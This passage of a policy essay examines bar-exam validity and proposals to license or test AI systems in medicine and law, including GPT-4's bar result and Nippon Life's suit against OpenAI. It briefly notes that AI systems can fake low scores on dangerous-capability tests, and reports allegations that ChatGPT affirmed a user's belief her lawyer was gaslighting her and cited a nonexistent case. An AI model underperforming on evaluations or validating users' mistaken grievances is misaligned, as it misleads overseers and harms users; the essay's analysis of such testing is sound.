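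She shares some of Kane's reasons, such as the lack of a good general measure of legal work. She adds that poor work by new lawyers might mean only that the cut score was too low, not that the exam itself was flawed. Lawyers who know the law may also fail their clients because they are disorganized, dishonest or drinking too much, and some of those problems begin years after the exam.

The reply is convincing against studies of discipline late in a career, since nobody should expect an exam taken at 26 to predict whether a lawyer will steal from a client at 50. But a candidate's competence on exam day should matter to a court only for what it implies about the work she is about to do. Case herself writes that a lack of competence would harm practice and put clients at risk, and Kane says that candidates with low scores will have substantial difficulty performing adequately. Both are predictions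 about new lawyers, though not about their whole careers.

Kane's idea of the exam as a necessary minimum is a stronger defense for the examiners. On this view, legal knowledge is like eyesight for drivers. Too little is dangerous, but above a certain level, more adds little. Scores should then correlate only weakly with good practice among people who have passed, so the Nevada result is consistent with Kane's view.

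If the bar exam only identified people who fall below a minimum level of competence, ratings should drop sharply below the cut score and level off above it. Scott and colleagues plotted ratings against first-attempt scores without assuming any particular shape, and got roughly a straight line with no sign of a threshold. But the only people below the cut score in their data were the 84 who later passed, so the plot can't show how people who never learn enough to pass would perform.

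Besides expert review of the questions, Case relied on correlations between test scores and grades. Scores on different parts of the exam correlate with each other and, as expected, with law school grades and LSAT scores. This is useful evidence that the exam measures a consistent kind of academic legal ability. But law school grades and LSAT scores also come from tests, so their agreement with the exam doesn't show that any of them measures how well someone handles a client's case.

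### How to test the claim about present competence

The examiners' claim is narrower than a forecast, so it is easier to test. Researchers would need a sample of candidates that includes people who failed, and a measure of their work from about the same time as the exam. They could give several hundred candidates realistic tasks in the weeks after the exam, such as interviewing an actor playing a client, researching an unfamiliar question and drafting advice. Experienced lawyers who did not know the exam scores would grade the results. People who failed could be included because nobody needs a license to take part in a simulation.

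If Kane is right, candidates well below the cut score should do much worse than those just above it, and many should make mistakes that would hurt a client. If the two groups did about equally well, the exam would be keeping out people who were ready to practice. The study would need many tasks per person, for the same reason that medical examiners learned so little from a few bedside observations. It would be expensive, but a national examining body could afford to try it on a modest scale.

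Researchers could also study lawyers in real practice. Oregon lets some law graduates qualify by working under a licensed lawyer and submitting a portfolio of their work, according to *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing*. If these candidates also agreed to sit the bar exam, researchers could compare the two results. Markovic notes that four states allowed some graduates to practice without an exam in 2020 because of the pandemic. Researchers could compare their work with that of graduates from the same schools who took the exam a year earlier or later. Washington lowered its cut score retroactively, which made licenses available to people who had failed under the old standard. Some of them should now be in practice, and researchers could compare them with lawyers who scored a few points higher.

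If competent practice requires the knowledge the bar exam covers, most good lawyers should be able to pass it. Scott and colleagues describe an experiment in which a researcher named Foster gave a simulated MBE to 16 practicing lawyers, all recognized as "super lawyers." None of them would have passed, and those who had practiced longest answered the fewest questions correctly. The sample was small, the lawyers had nothing at stake, and they had specialized, whereas a new lawyer might take on any kind of case. Still, the result suggests that much of what candidates memorize for the MBE is not necessary for good practice later on. Examiners could respond by repeating the experiment with a few hundred lawyers in their second or third year, who are close to the stage the exam is meant to cover.

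### Which inferences the evidence supports

Scoring and generalization, two of the four inferences between Ruth's answers and her license, have good support. A court can be fairly confident that a candidate with a high score would also do well on another version of the exam. Failures such as California's in February 2025 came from skipping established procedures.

The weak step in the argument for the bar exam is the inference from scores to performance in practice. Surveys show that the exam covers subjects new lawyers need, and the Nevada ratings show a slight tendency for people with higher scores to do better work. But nobody has tested the main claim of the exam's defenders, that people who fail could not safely represent clients. The claim is plausible for candidates who fail by a wide margin, but there is hardly any evidence about those who fail by a few points.

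The decision to admit or reject depends on extrapolation, so it can't be better supported than that extrapolation. Rozema's results give some support for requiring an exam at all, but no study has shown that one cut score within the usual range protects the public better than another.

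## Proposals to make AI systems pass a test

The evidence linking lawyers' exam scores to the quality of their later work is weak, yet several recent proposals would use tests to decide what an AI system may do. Two groups of health researchers have proposed licenses for medical AI. A lawyer and a computer scientist want to certify software that helps people who represent themselves in court, and two US senators have proposed mandatory testing of the most powerful general-purpose models.

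Anyone designing such a scheme has to decide what to test, who gives the test, what counts as a pass, what the license permits, when it expires and who is responsible for harm. The bar exam is a precedent only for tests of competence at a job, such as the medical and legal ones. The senators' bill is about dangerous capabilities, and a high score on a test for those is a bad result.

### A license for medical AI

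The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI as a device. It has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, most built for one task, such as classifying lung lesions. A general-purpose language model might interpret a scan, suggest a dose and advise the patient, so nobody can list all its uses on a label. *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) gives two further reasons why the device rules fit these models badly. Developers keep changing a model after regulators review it, and one company may build the model while others adapt it, so nobody is clearly accountable.

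In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, an opinion article in JAMA Internal Medicine, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) argue that a license would work better. They think it may still be too early for AI to practice independently. Their model is the nurse practitioner or physician assistant, who often works under an agreement with a physician.

Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania where Bressman is a fellow, has published the plan's main table. A developer would put its model through technical tests of defined competencies, listed in the table as AI national board examinations. The model would then work under supervision in accredited hospitals before receiving a license that lists its functions, the patients it may serve and how independently it may act. Each hospital could set tighter limits than the license, much as it decides which operations a licensed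 surgeon may perform there. The developer would rerun updated tests every year. A new federal board would oversee the system, the FDA could keep its role before a product goes on sale, and state medical boards could handle discipline.

Liability would depend on how independently the system acts. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for high-risk functions, and the developer for low-risk functions that the system performs more independently. The reason is presumably that whoever makes the final decision should be liable for it. But this makes the developer liable where the stakes are lowest, and a clinician with two minutes to check a recommendation may have little chance of catching an error. An October 2026 brief from the American Medical Association has a better rule, which ties responsibility to each party's authority, information and ability to prevent harm, according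 to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026).

The published outline of the plan gives no passing score, and nobody seems close to agreeing on one. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, chief executive of the Coalition for Health AI, who asked whether 95, 80 or 70 percent accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, and said, "We don't know the answer to these questions." A single percentage could not settle the matter, because if 5 patients in 100 have sepsis, an algorithm that never raises the alarm is 95 percent accurate.

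Other physicians were interested but cautious. Liam McCoy, a neurology resident and AI ethicist, told Medscape that he wants tests designed for AI instead of adapted board exams, because a model can do extremely well on one test and fail badly on another (reposted by Awesome Capital as *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?*, 2026). The journal's own editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, 2025), calls the plan "a clever thought experiment." Rittenberg and her co-authors expect that a central regulator will still have to assess each model's potential for harm before anyone uses it, and they doubt that anything like a medical board could acquire the necessary expertise in AI. Bressman conceded to Medscape that many details were open, and said that oversight after release, perhaps the most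 important part, was not the FDA's strength.

### Above the human median

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a bolder plan in JAMA in April 2026. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Hodges, 2026) reproduces its opening, which concerns systems that decide on care without a clinician reviewing each case. The United States is running short of physicians. Bergman told Penn LDI that AI tools for existing clinicians can extend the supply only to a limited degree, whereas systems that handle some care on their own would add to it.

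Bergman's example is a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians. An AI system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, which physicians take during their training, and on any relevant specialty exam. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would get a one- or two-year license for defined work in that setting. For example, it might take patients' histories and recommend next steps but need a clinician's approval to prescribe.

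A clinic without physicians has few people to review those cases or approve those prescriptions. Clinicians elsewhere could do so remotely, but at first the system would then take up the time of clinicians, whose shortage it is meant to relieve.

The median is also a much higher standard than human candidates have to meet. One candidate in eight would reach the median on all three steps if their results on each were unrelated, and half would if every candidate had the same rank each time. The true share probably lies between these figures, so the rule would reject at least half of the people who take the exams.

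A stricter standard makes some sense for an AI system because every copy repeats its mistakes. But a higher score is only further evidence of the knowledge the exam tests, and Kane claims only that the knowledge tested by licensing exams is necessary for good practice. The median also depends on who takes the exam. If next year's medical students did better, the AI system would need a higher score even though its patients would be no harder to treat. A cut score based on a minimally qualified candidate avoids this problem.

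The supervised period would therefore have to supply most of the evidence about practice. Bergman gives a good reason to insist on it. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals bought to warn of sepsis, showed that good results reported by a vendor do not guarantee the same with a hospital's own patients. If results from one set of patients may not carry over to another, exam results are even less likely to carry over to practice.

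Under this plan, Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the Department of Health and Human Services, fund it with fees from developers, and make its certification binding on the states. The clinic or hospital using the system would have to check it locally, report harm, and carry what Bergman calls "real responsibility."

### Licensing a company or a function

The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a very different proposal, written as a model bill for state legislatures. The institute is a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, but neither state passed one.

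This bill would license a company to diagnose, treat and prescribe through AI. Nonalgorithmic, a publication by the physician Azra Bihorac, describes the terms. A new company would get a provisional license for two years, and a full one once its performance at least matched that of "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider." If the state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would get the provisional license on its own sworn statement. A slow or understaffed agency could therefore license a company whose system no outsider had checked. The physician named as the company's medical director would not automatically be liable for the system's output.

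The AMA also uses the word "licensure" for AI, but to mean permission for a system to do a defined clinical job. It rejects licensing AI systems to practice medicine, and the title of its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* continues "Not AI." The AMA represents physicians, who would compete with such systems. The Cicero Institute's bill addresses this conflict with a finding that regulation must not protect the economic interests of human practitioners, but the bill would itself benefit AI companies, for example by capping some damages.

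Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior official at the FDA, objects to treating AI systems as clinicians. Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) summarizes an article in which he calls an AI agent "a technology product sold for profit" and points out that it can affect more people in a day than any clinician. He adds that the same software may be riskier when anyone can use it than when a patient's own physician recommends it. An exam of the software alone can't measure that difference in risk, because the software is identical in both cases.

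Some legislation relies on a human license instead. California's SB 903, which the legislature passed in 2026, would let an AI system score a standard mental health questionnaire but leave a licensed professional to interpret the score. TechNet, a technology industry group, complained that this put "a clinician bottleneck" in front of screening tools.

Utah, which has been testing an AI system for renewing prescriptions, published a draft law in November 2026 that sorts clinical AI by what a clinician does before the system acts. An assistive system only makes suggestions. A directive system acts under an approved written protocol, and a clinician reviews the result later. An autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the company would be held responsible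 as a provider and would have no protection from malpractice claims. Officials have asked for comments and may still change the draft.

### Certifying legal help one task at a time

American states reserve most legal advice, court representation and drafting of legal documents for licensed lawyers. *Certifying Legal AI Assistants for Unrepresented Litigants* (Bonardi and Branting, 2024) argues that a key purpose of these rules is to protect people from wrong advice. If tests show that a program's advice is accurate, that reason no longer applies, and barring the program from giving it harms people who cannot afford a lawyer. Some of them already use chatbots in court cases, sometimes to their disadvantage.

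The ban exists in large part to prevent wrong advice, but accuracy tests don't cover the other reasons for it. Lawyers also have to keep clients' secrets and avoid conflicts of interest, and a client can complain to an authority that can take away a lawyer's license.

Bonardi and Branting's plan starts from six tasks: giving general information, finding out what the person wants and what happened, identifying a legal remedy, judging whether the facts would support it, predicting the outcome, and drafting a court document. The software would have to pass a separate test for each task, using benchmarks, which are public sets of questions with known answers. The authority that regulates lawyers, or preferably an outside certifier, would set the passing score. Software that passed could give specific advice without breaking the rules on unauthorized practice of law. Utah and several other jurisdictions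 already grant temporary exemptions in regulatory sandboxes, programs that let companies try out new legal services. Bonardi and Branting want these exemptions to become permanent and more common.

They suggest some possible passing scores. For predictions, they use the f-measure, which combines precision (the share of predicted successes that are real) with recall (the share of real successes that the system predicts):

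f-measure = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 tenants ask a court to order repairs and 20 succeed. A system predicts success for 25 of them and is right about 19. Its precision is 0.76, its recall is 0.95, and its f-measure is 0.84. It would fail the suggested f-measure standard of 0.95, even though it was right about 93 of the 100 cases. The f-measure is a sensible measure because a system could get 80 cases right just by predicting that every tenant will lose.

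The measure for drafting is much worse. A BLEU score measures how closely a document's wording matches a model answer, and the suggested standard is an 85 percent match. A good reply to an eviction claim could fail because it used different words. A 200-word reply that left out one "not" would match the model answer almost perfectly, even if the omission admitted what the tenant meant to deny.

Passing each task separately is also weak evidence that an assistant can do the whole job. If an assistant handled each of the six tasks correctly 95 percent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all six right in only 74 percent of cases. An early error, such as a misunderstood fact, could also spoil everything that followed. A certifier could also test complete cases, with an actor who leaves out the important email, as Ruth's client did.

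The benchmarks are not ready either. Bonardi and Branting match a dataset to every task, but the one for general legal information uses questions from China's national judicial exam. They offer the datasets as proof that suitable tests are possible, and accept that many cover only one jurisdiction or area of law. An assistant for tenants in Ohio, for example, would need tests on Ohio housing law.

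Even so, their approach avoids one weakness of the bar exam. Ruth's license lets her take almost any case, although her exam sampled only a few subjects. An assistant certified to draft replies to eviction claims would have taken a test on that task, so the certifier would have to extrapolate less from the result.

### When a high score is the bad result

As an AI system becomes more capable as a doctor, it may become more likely to fail a test for biological weapons risk. A medical examiner wants candidates to know how infections spread, but an official worried about biological weapons wants the system to do badly on questions about making a virus spread faster, which draw on some of the same knowledge.

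Low scores are also easier to fake than high ones. Anyone can fail the bar exam by leaving the answers blank, but passing it without cheating requires some knowledge of law. A low score on a test for dangerous capabilities is therefore convincing only if the testers tried hard to get the system's best performance, by asking in different ways, giving it useful tools, and attempting jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. Bar examiners don't have to do this because candidates already have good reason to do their best.

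The response to a bad result also differs. A law graduate who fails can study and retake the exam, while a developer whose model shows a dangerous ability can add safeguards, restrict who may use it, or keep it private. If the developer relies on safeguards, someone has to test whether they withstand people trying to defeat them. The character check, which an able candidate can still fail, is the part of bar admission closest to this.

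A system may need both kinds of test, because a harmless model can still give bad legal advice, and one that gives excellent advice may also be able to help someone attack a power grid.

### The Senate bill on frontier models

The idea of licensing the most capable models drew wide attention in 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities." The agency could also revoke the license, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*.

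US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a narrower bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). Hawley introduced it on September 29, 2025, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. One chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips would need about 116 days.

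Developers of these systems would have to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over code, training data and the model's parameters. The testers would gather data on how likely the system was to cause serious incidents and report the risks to the developer. They would use jailbreaks at least as strong as those they expected in the real world. Anyone who refused to take part, or released a system without taking part, would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

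The bill has no cut score. It requires developers to take part and supply the material. This is easy to check, as was attendance at dinners at the Inns of Court. A developer that does both has complied, even if the tests show that its system could help someone build a weapon.

A good argument for starting this way is that nobody yet knows where to set the limit. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Energy would have to use the test results to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including any licensing requirements. California's February 2025 exam shows the risk of skipping such trials. But until Congress acted on the recommendation, the bill would give the government no power to stop the release of a system that its testers had found dangerous.

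The White House has since proposed voluntary review before release for some of the most powerful models, according to Penn LDI. Bergman told the institute that such review examines the model, while the risk to patients arises where a clinic uses it.

### Objections to licensing before use

Delay can hurt the people a license is meant to protect. A patient in Bergman's rural clinic may now wait weeks for an appointment or drive for hours, and a tenant facing eviction next month cannot wait a year for a certifier. Slow approval would also push people toward general-purpose chatbots that nobody has tested for these uses. It is unclear whether S. 2938 would require a developer to wait for test results before releasing a system, and the bill sets no deadline for producing them.

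The supervised work would cost more than the exam, which a computer can take in hours. Reviewing 2,000 cases at ten minutes each would take clinicians 333 hours, and a license limited to one setting might require the same effort again at the next clinic. Retesting would also cost money. A developer that updates its model every month would release about eleven untested versions between annual exams, but requiring a new exam for each version would delay fixes as well as new features.

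Deciding what a license should cover may be the hardest problem. Lawyers have not managed to define their own work. Bonardi and Branting note that an American Bar Association task force gave up on a single definition in 2003, and that a New York group fell back on "You know it when you see it" in 2024. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, warn that lawyers may propose AI rules that are technically impossible. A license covering every use of a general-purpose model would probably be such a rule, because nobody could test every use. The computing threshold in S. 2938 is easier to apply, but it measures how much computing went into training, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less.

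A license might also reassure people without protecting them. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said in The Verge's *The Senate’s hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly* that licensing could become a "superficial checkbox exercise" for companies that faced no real liability when their systems went wrong. The automatic license in the Cicero Institute's bill comes close to such an exercise.

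Sharma (2025) traces the fault to an earlier stage, when engineers do not know how to build better systems or their employers tell them not to. If that is right, licensing engineers might do more good than licensing their products. The bar exam would also be a closer precedent for licensing engineers, since they, like lawyers, are people who study, take exams and can lose a license.

The main alternative to licensing is to let companies release systems and hold them liable for the harm. McCoy expects malpractice suits and similar cases to produce many of the safeguards for medical AI. Liability works well when people can see that they have been harmed and by whom. It works badly for much legal advice, where clients often cannot tell, and for disasters that a company could not pay for. The case for testing before use is therefore strongest where mistakes are hard to notice or reverse, and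 weak for a program that only explains how to file a form.

| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman and colleagues | Bonardi and Branting | Cicero Institute | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is tested | Defined clinical competencies, then supervised work | Medical licensing and specialty exams, then supervised work | Accuracy on each legal task | Performance in practice; no set exam | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards |
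| Who tests | Federal board, FDA and accredited hospitals | New federal office and the clinic using the system | Regulator of lawyers or an outside certifier | State, or the company's own statement if the state misses its deadline | Department of Energy |
| What passes | Minimum scores, not yet set | Human median or above, then adequate supervised work | A set score for each task | The standard of a reasonably prudent human provider | No pass mark; the developer must take part |
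| What it permits | Listed functions, patients and level of autonomy | Defined work in one setting | Legal help for people without a lawyer | Clinical services, up to full autonomy | Release of the system |
| When it expires | Retest every year | After one or two years | No set term | Provisional license lasts two years | Program ends after seven years unless renewed |
| Who answers for harm | Clinician and hospital, or the developer at higher autonomy | Largely the institution using the system | Exemption alone does not settle it | The company, with a cap on some damages | Not covered; fines apply only to breaking the testing rules |

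## What a human exam score says about an AI system

Bergman and colleagues propose that an AI system take physicians' licensing exams and match the median human score. Their plan assumes that a score means roughly the same thing for an AI system as for a person. Examiners can reasonably infer more about a human candidate than the questions cover. No one has tested whether Ruth would ask a client for a missing email, but nearly everyone who can answer 200 questions on contracts, evidence and property has spent years in school and even longer dealing with other people. A bar exam can be short because examiners take for granted much of what they don't test.

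### What examiners take for granted

Physicians take their board exams around the end of medical school, so examinees can be presumed to have had medical training. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (Jabbour, Chang and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and concludes that right answers on such exams do not generally show that a model has the abilities of the people who pass. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) adds that examiners refined these exams over decades by watching how people performed, and that there is no compelling reason to assume the exams work the same way for models.

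A heart rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may display a number, but the robot has no pulse. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use this comparison to argue that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI systems altogether. The technical condition they want researchers to check is measurement invariance, which means that people or systems with the same ability get the same range of scores whatever group they belong to. In simplified form, their model of a score is:

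score = starting level + weight × ability + error

Suppose the starting level for law graduates is 20 and the weight is 10. Leaving error aside, a score of 70 then implies an ability of 5. If the starting level for AI models is 50, perhaps because they have absorbed so much legal text, the same score implies an ability of only 2. The exam would still rank the models correctly against each other, since a higher score would mean more ability. But a model with the same score as Ruth would be much less able than she is.

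Sühr and colleagues draw their main example from personality tests, where it is unclear whether a model has the trait at all. Their argument is weaker for legal knowledge. If a model picks the right remedy for a late delivery, and keeps doing so when the question changes, we can reasonably say it knows that piece of contract law. The problem arises when someone uses the score as evidence of abilities that no question tested.

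### How the inference fails

If a model chooses the same correct option as Ruth in the late-delivery question, scoring works the same way for both. Generalization may even be easier to support for the model if the test questions were not in its training data, because examiners can give it thousands of them in an afternoon.

The buyer then comes in for advice but doesn't bring the email in which he agreed to a later date. To advise him well, a lawyer must know the rule, notice that something is missing, ask about it, and perhaps tell him that he has no case. The exam tested knowledge of the rule. Ruth's result is also indirect evidence about the other skills, because the schooling and ordinary experience that taught her contract law usually teach people to ask questions too.

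Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 percent of law graduates who pass the exam would ask about the email, compared with 50 percent of those who fail. A pass is then evidence that a graduate would ask, even though the exam didn't test this. Now suppose that 60 percent of models would ask, whether or not they pass. A pass is then no evidence that a model would ask, and if an authority relied on it, two in five of the models it licensed would advise the buyer on the wrong facts.

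None of this shows that models are bad at asking questions, and a model might do it better and more patiently than Ruth. But if a model's exam score doesn't predict its untested abilities, someone has to test those abilities directly.

Models' abilities also tend to go together. The models that do best on exams tend to write better computer code and essays, so the assumption that passing and failing models are equally likely to ask is probably too pessimistic. A buyer therefore has some reason to prefer the model with the higher score, but can't tell from that score how the model compares with a lawyer who has the same one, because the starting levels may still differ.

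### GPT-4's bar exam result

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Examination, scoring in about the top 10 percent of candidates. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reports that the law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito put the combined score at 297. That score would pass even in Arizona, which has a high cut score of 273.

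The National Conference of Bar Examiners does not publish percentiles for the exam, so OpenAI had to get GPT-4's percentile from another source. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that the percentile was consistent with a chart from Illinois's February 2019 exam. Most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4's score with those of other groups.

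| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. The last row follows from Martínez's estimate that 31 percent of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common passing score. GPT-4 beat 62 percent of all first-time candidates, which includes those 31 percent and another 31 percent who passed. Since 69 percent passed, GPT-4 did better than 31 ÷ 69, or 45 percent, of the candidates who passed.

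These are also estimates. Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve and worked out its width from New York's pass rates. For the separate parts, he assumed that anyone who scored below 135 on one part failed the whole exam, which he admits is implausible, so the 15th percentile for written work is rough. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject his conclusion.

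The percentile hardly matters for licensing, because 297 is a passing score in every state that uses the exam. But OpenAI had made a claim about rank, and many people took it as a comparison with lawyers. The right group for that comparison is people who passed the exam, and GPT-4 scored slightly below the middle of that group.

Martínez also reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score almost exactly, with 75.6 percent of answers right compared with 75.7 percent in the original study. The written score was less reliable. The original study's graders were lawyers on its research team who had no official scoring guide and no training as bar examiners. They compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers from Maryland whose scores are unknown, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's.

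Still, the graders would have had to overscore GPT-4's written work by more than 32 points to turn a fail into a pass. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice part and 140 on the written part, where it needed only 108 to reach New York's cut score of 266. About 97 percent of first-time candidates score above 108 on the written part, so the pass is much more secure than the percentile.

The score also depended on the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9 percent of the multiple-choice questions right when told only to answer the question, and 79.5 percent when given detailed instructions and several worked examples. Those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles among people who passed. A tenant who types a question into a chatbot supplies no worked examples, so an exam for AI systems would have to test the set-up that the public will use.

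### Results since GPT-4

Later models do much better. *Capabilities of GPT-5 on Multimodal Medical Reasoning* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly answered about 95 percent of sample questions from the US Medical Licensing Examination. Human candidates typically need about 60 percent to pass. In law, *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s* (Blair-Stanek and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 earned grades from B to A+ on eight final exams at the University of Maryland's law school. The models available in late 2026 are more capable than GPT-5 or o3.

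The B was in administrative law. The model's training data ended shortly before the Supreme Court overturned the *Chevron* doctrine in June 2024, so it did not know about the ruling. The doctrine had told courts to defer to federal agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. A student taking the course would almost certainly have heard about the change. A good grade in the subject therefore shows that a student's knowledge is roughly up to date, though no examiner sets out to test that. A model's knowledge ends with its training data unless it searches for newer information. Search tools have made this gap easier to close, but an examiner who thinks only of human candidates could easily miss it.

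### Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI

People without lawyers already use chatbots in court. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18 percent of filings by people who represent themselves. One such person is central to a lawsuit that the American insurer Nippon Life (2026) filed against OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on March 4, 2026.

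In January 2024, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against Nippon Life and gave up her right to sue over it. A year later, she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her she could not. Nippon Life alleges that she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and that ChatGPT said he was. She fired her lawyers. According to the insurer, she then used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case, a second lawsuit and dozens of other filings, one of which cited a court decision that does not exist. Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of inducing her to break the settlement, helping her abuse the courts and practicing law without a license. It seeks $300,000 for its costs and $10 million in punitive damages.

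Nippon Life's complaint mentions the bar exam once, in a paragraph noting that ChatGPT passed with 297 but has no license. It does not allege that OpenAI's marketing of the result contributed to Dela Torre's belief that ChatGPT could act as her lawyer. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* nevertheless attributes to the complaint the claim that this marketing contributed directly to her belief, and an article in the National Law Review lists the marketing among the complaint's key points. An advertised exam score could well encourage people to trust a chatbot, but this case is not yet evidence that it did.

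The judge in Dela Torre's original case ruled on her motion in February 2025, holding that the settlement was valid and that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit." No court has decided whether ChatGPT wrote the filings, whether writing them amounts to practicing law, or whether OpenAI is responsible. Nippon Life infers ChatGPT's authorship partly from the documents' style and icons. It also reports that ChatGPT gave the same false citation when asked about the nonexistent decision.

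OpenAI asked the court in May 2026 to end the case, arguing that people who misuse ChatGPT are responsible for faulty filings, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). The motion was still pending on October 9, when Kalish described both sides' arguments.

OpenAI wrote in its filing that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill," as quoted in The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*. Kalish thinks this conflicts with OpenAI's praise of ChatGPT as a help to people without lawyers. Both can be true, since a tool can be useful without knowing anything. But if ChatGPT has no legal skill, as OpenAI claims, its bar exam score was not evidence of legal skill.

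If the allegations are true, Dela Torre needed someone to tell her that her lawyer was right and that filing the motion would be a mistake. Ignorance of the law was not the main problem, since the motion relied on Rule 60(b), the federal rule for reopening a final judgment, and named two grounds that the rule recognizes. A bar examiner might have given points for that. But a bar exam doesn't test whether a candidate will give an angry client unwelcome advice. Lawyers have other reasons to give it, such as protecting their license and their reputation with local judges.

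### Exam scores and results in use

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports an Oxford-led trial of whether language models' medical knowledge helps the people who use them. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

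Working alone on the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 percent, no better than people without a model. Users often left out important symptoms, and when a model suggested the right condition, they did not always pick it out. The models' scores on medical exam questions did not predict these failures.

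The participants were healthy people acting out a scenario, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Both are reasons to repeat the trial with current models, but neither makes the exam score a good predictor, because the models had the relevant knowledge and most users still reached the wrong conclusion.

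A study in Kenya had a better result with one of the same models, GPT-4o. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 Nairobi clinics by clinicians with and without an AI assistant. The assistant checked the clinician's notes during the visit and warned of likely mistakes. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of the visits found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the group with the assistant. OpenAI took part in the study and has an interest in the result. Fewer errors in the notes also don't establish that patients recovered better, and patients in the two groups reported similar outcomes.

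GPT-4o would have had the same medical exam score in Nairobi as in the Oxford trial. But a medical exam doesn't test the ability to gather the facts or judge the advice, which trained clinicians did in Nairobi and members of the public had to do in the British trial. A license based on the score alone would treat the two uses alike.

In law, AI systems' results can be compared across two parts of one exam. Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over government contracts, must take a 50-question test and then write a judgment in two hours. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave the 2025 exam to three models under the same rules as the human candidates. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model, and built a search system that supplied the models with statutes, commentary and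 past decisions.

The models did satisfactorily on the knowledge test, but none passed the written judgment. Karp and colleagues blame invented material, wrong citations and weak legal argument. They describe a similar result in earlier research on Brazil's bar exam, where models passed the multiple-choice stage but wrote incomplete or procedurally defective petitions. The written judgment is still an exam task, based on a neat summary of the facts, and is easier than deciding a real dispute from a pile of documents. If models with good knowledge scores fail the easier task, those scores are poor evidence that they could do the harder one. These are 2025 models, though, and o3's law school grades suggest that written legal analysis was already improving quickly.

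The Polish team had practiced on five past exams, and its results on them looked good. It also had a language model grade the answers, a common way to save money, but the model's grades often differed from the official examining committee's. A developer that tests its own system this way could sincerely but wrongly expect it to pass.

### What a median score would screen out

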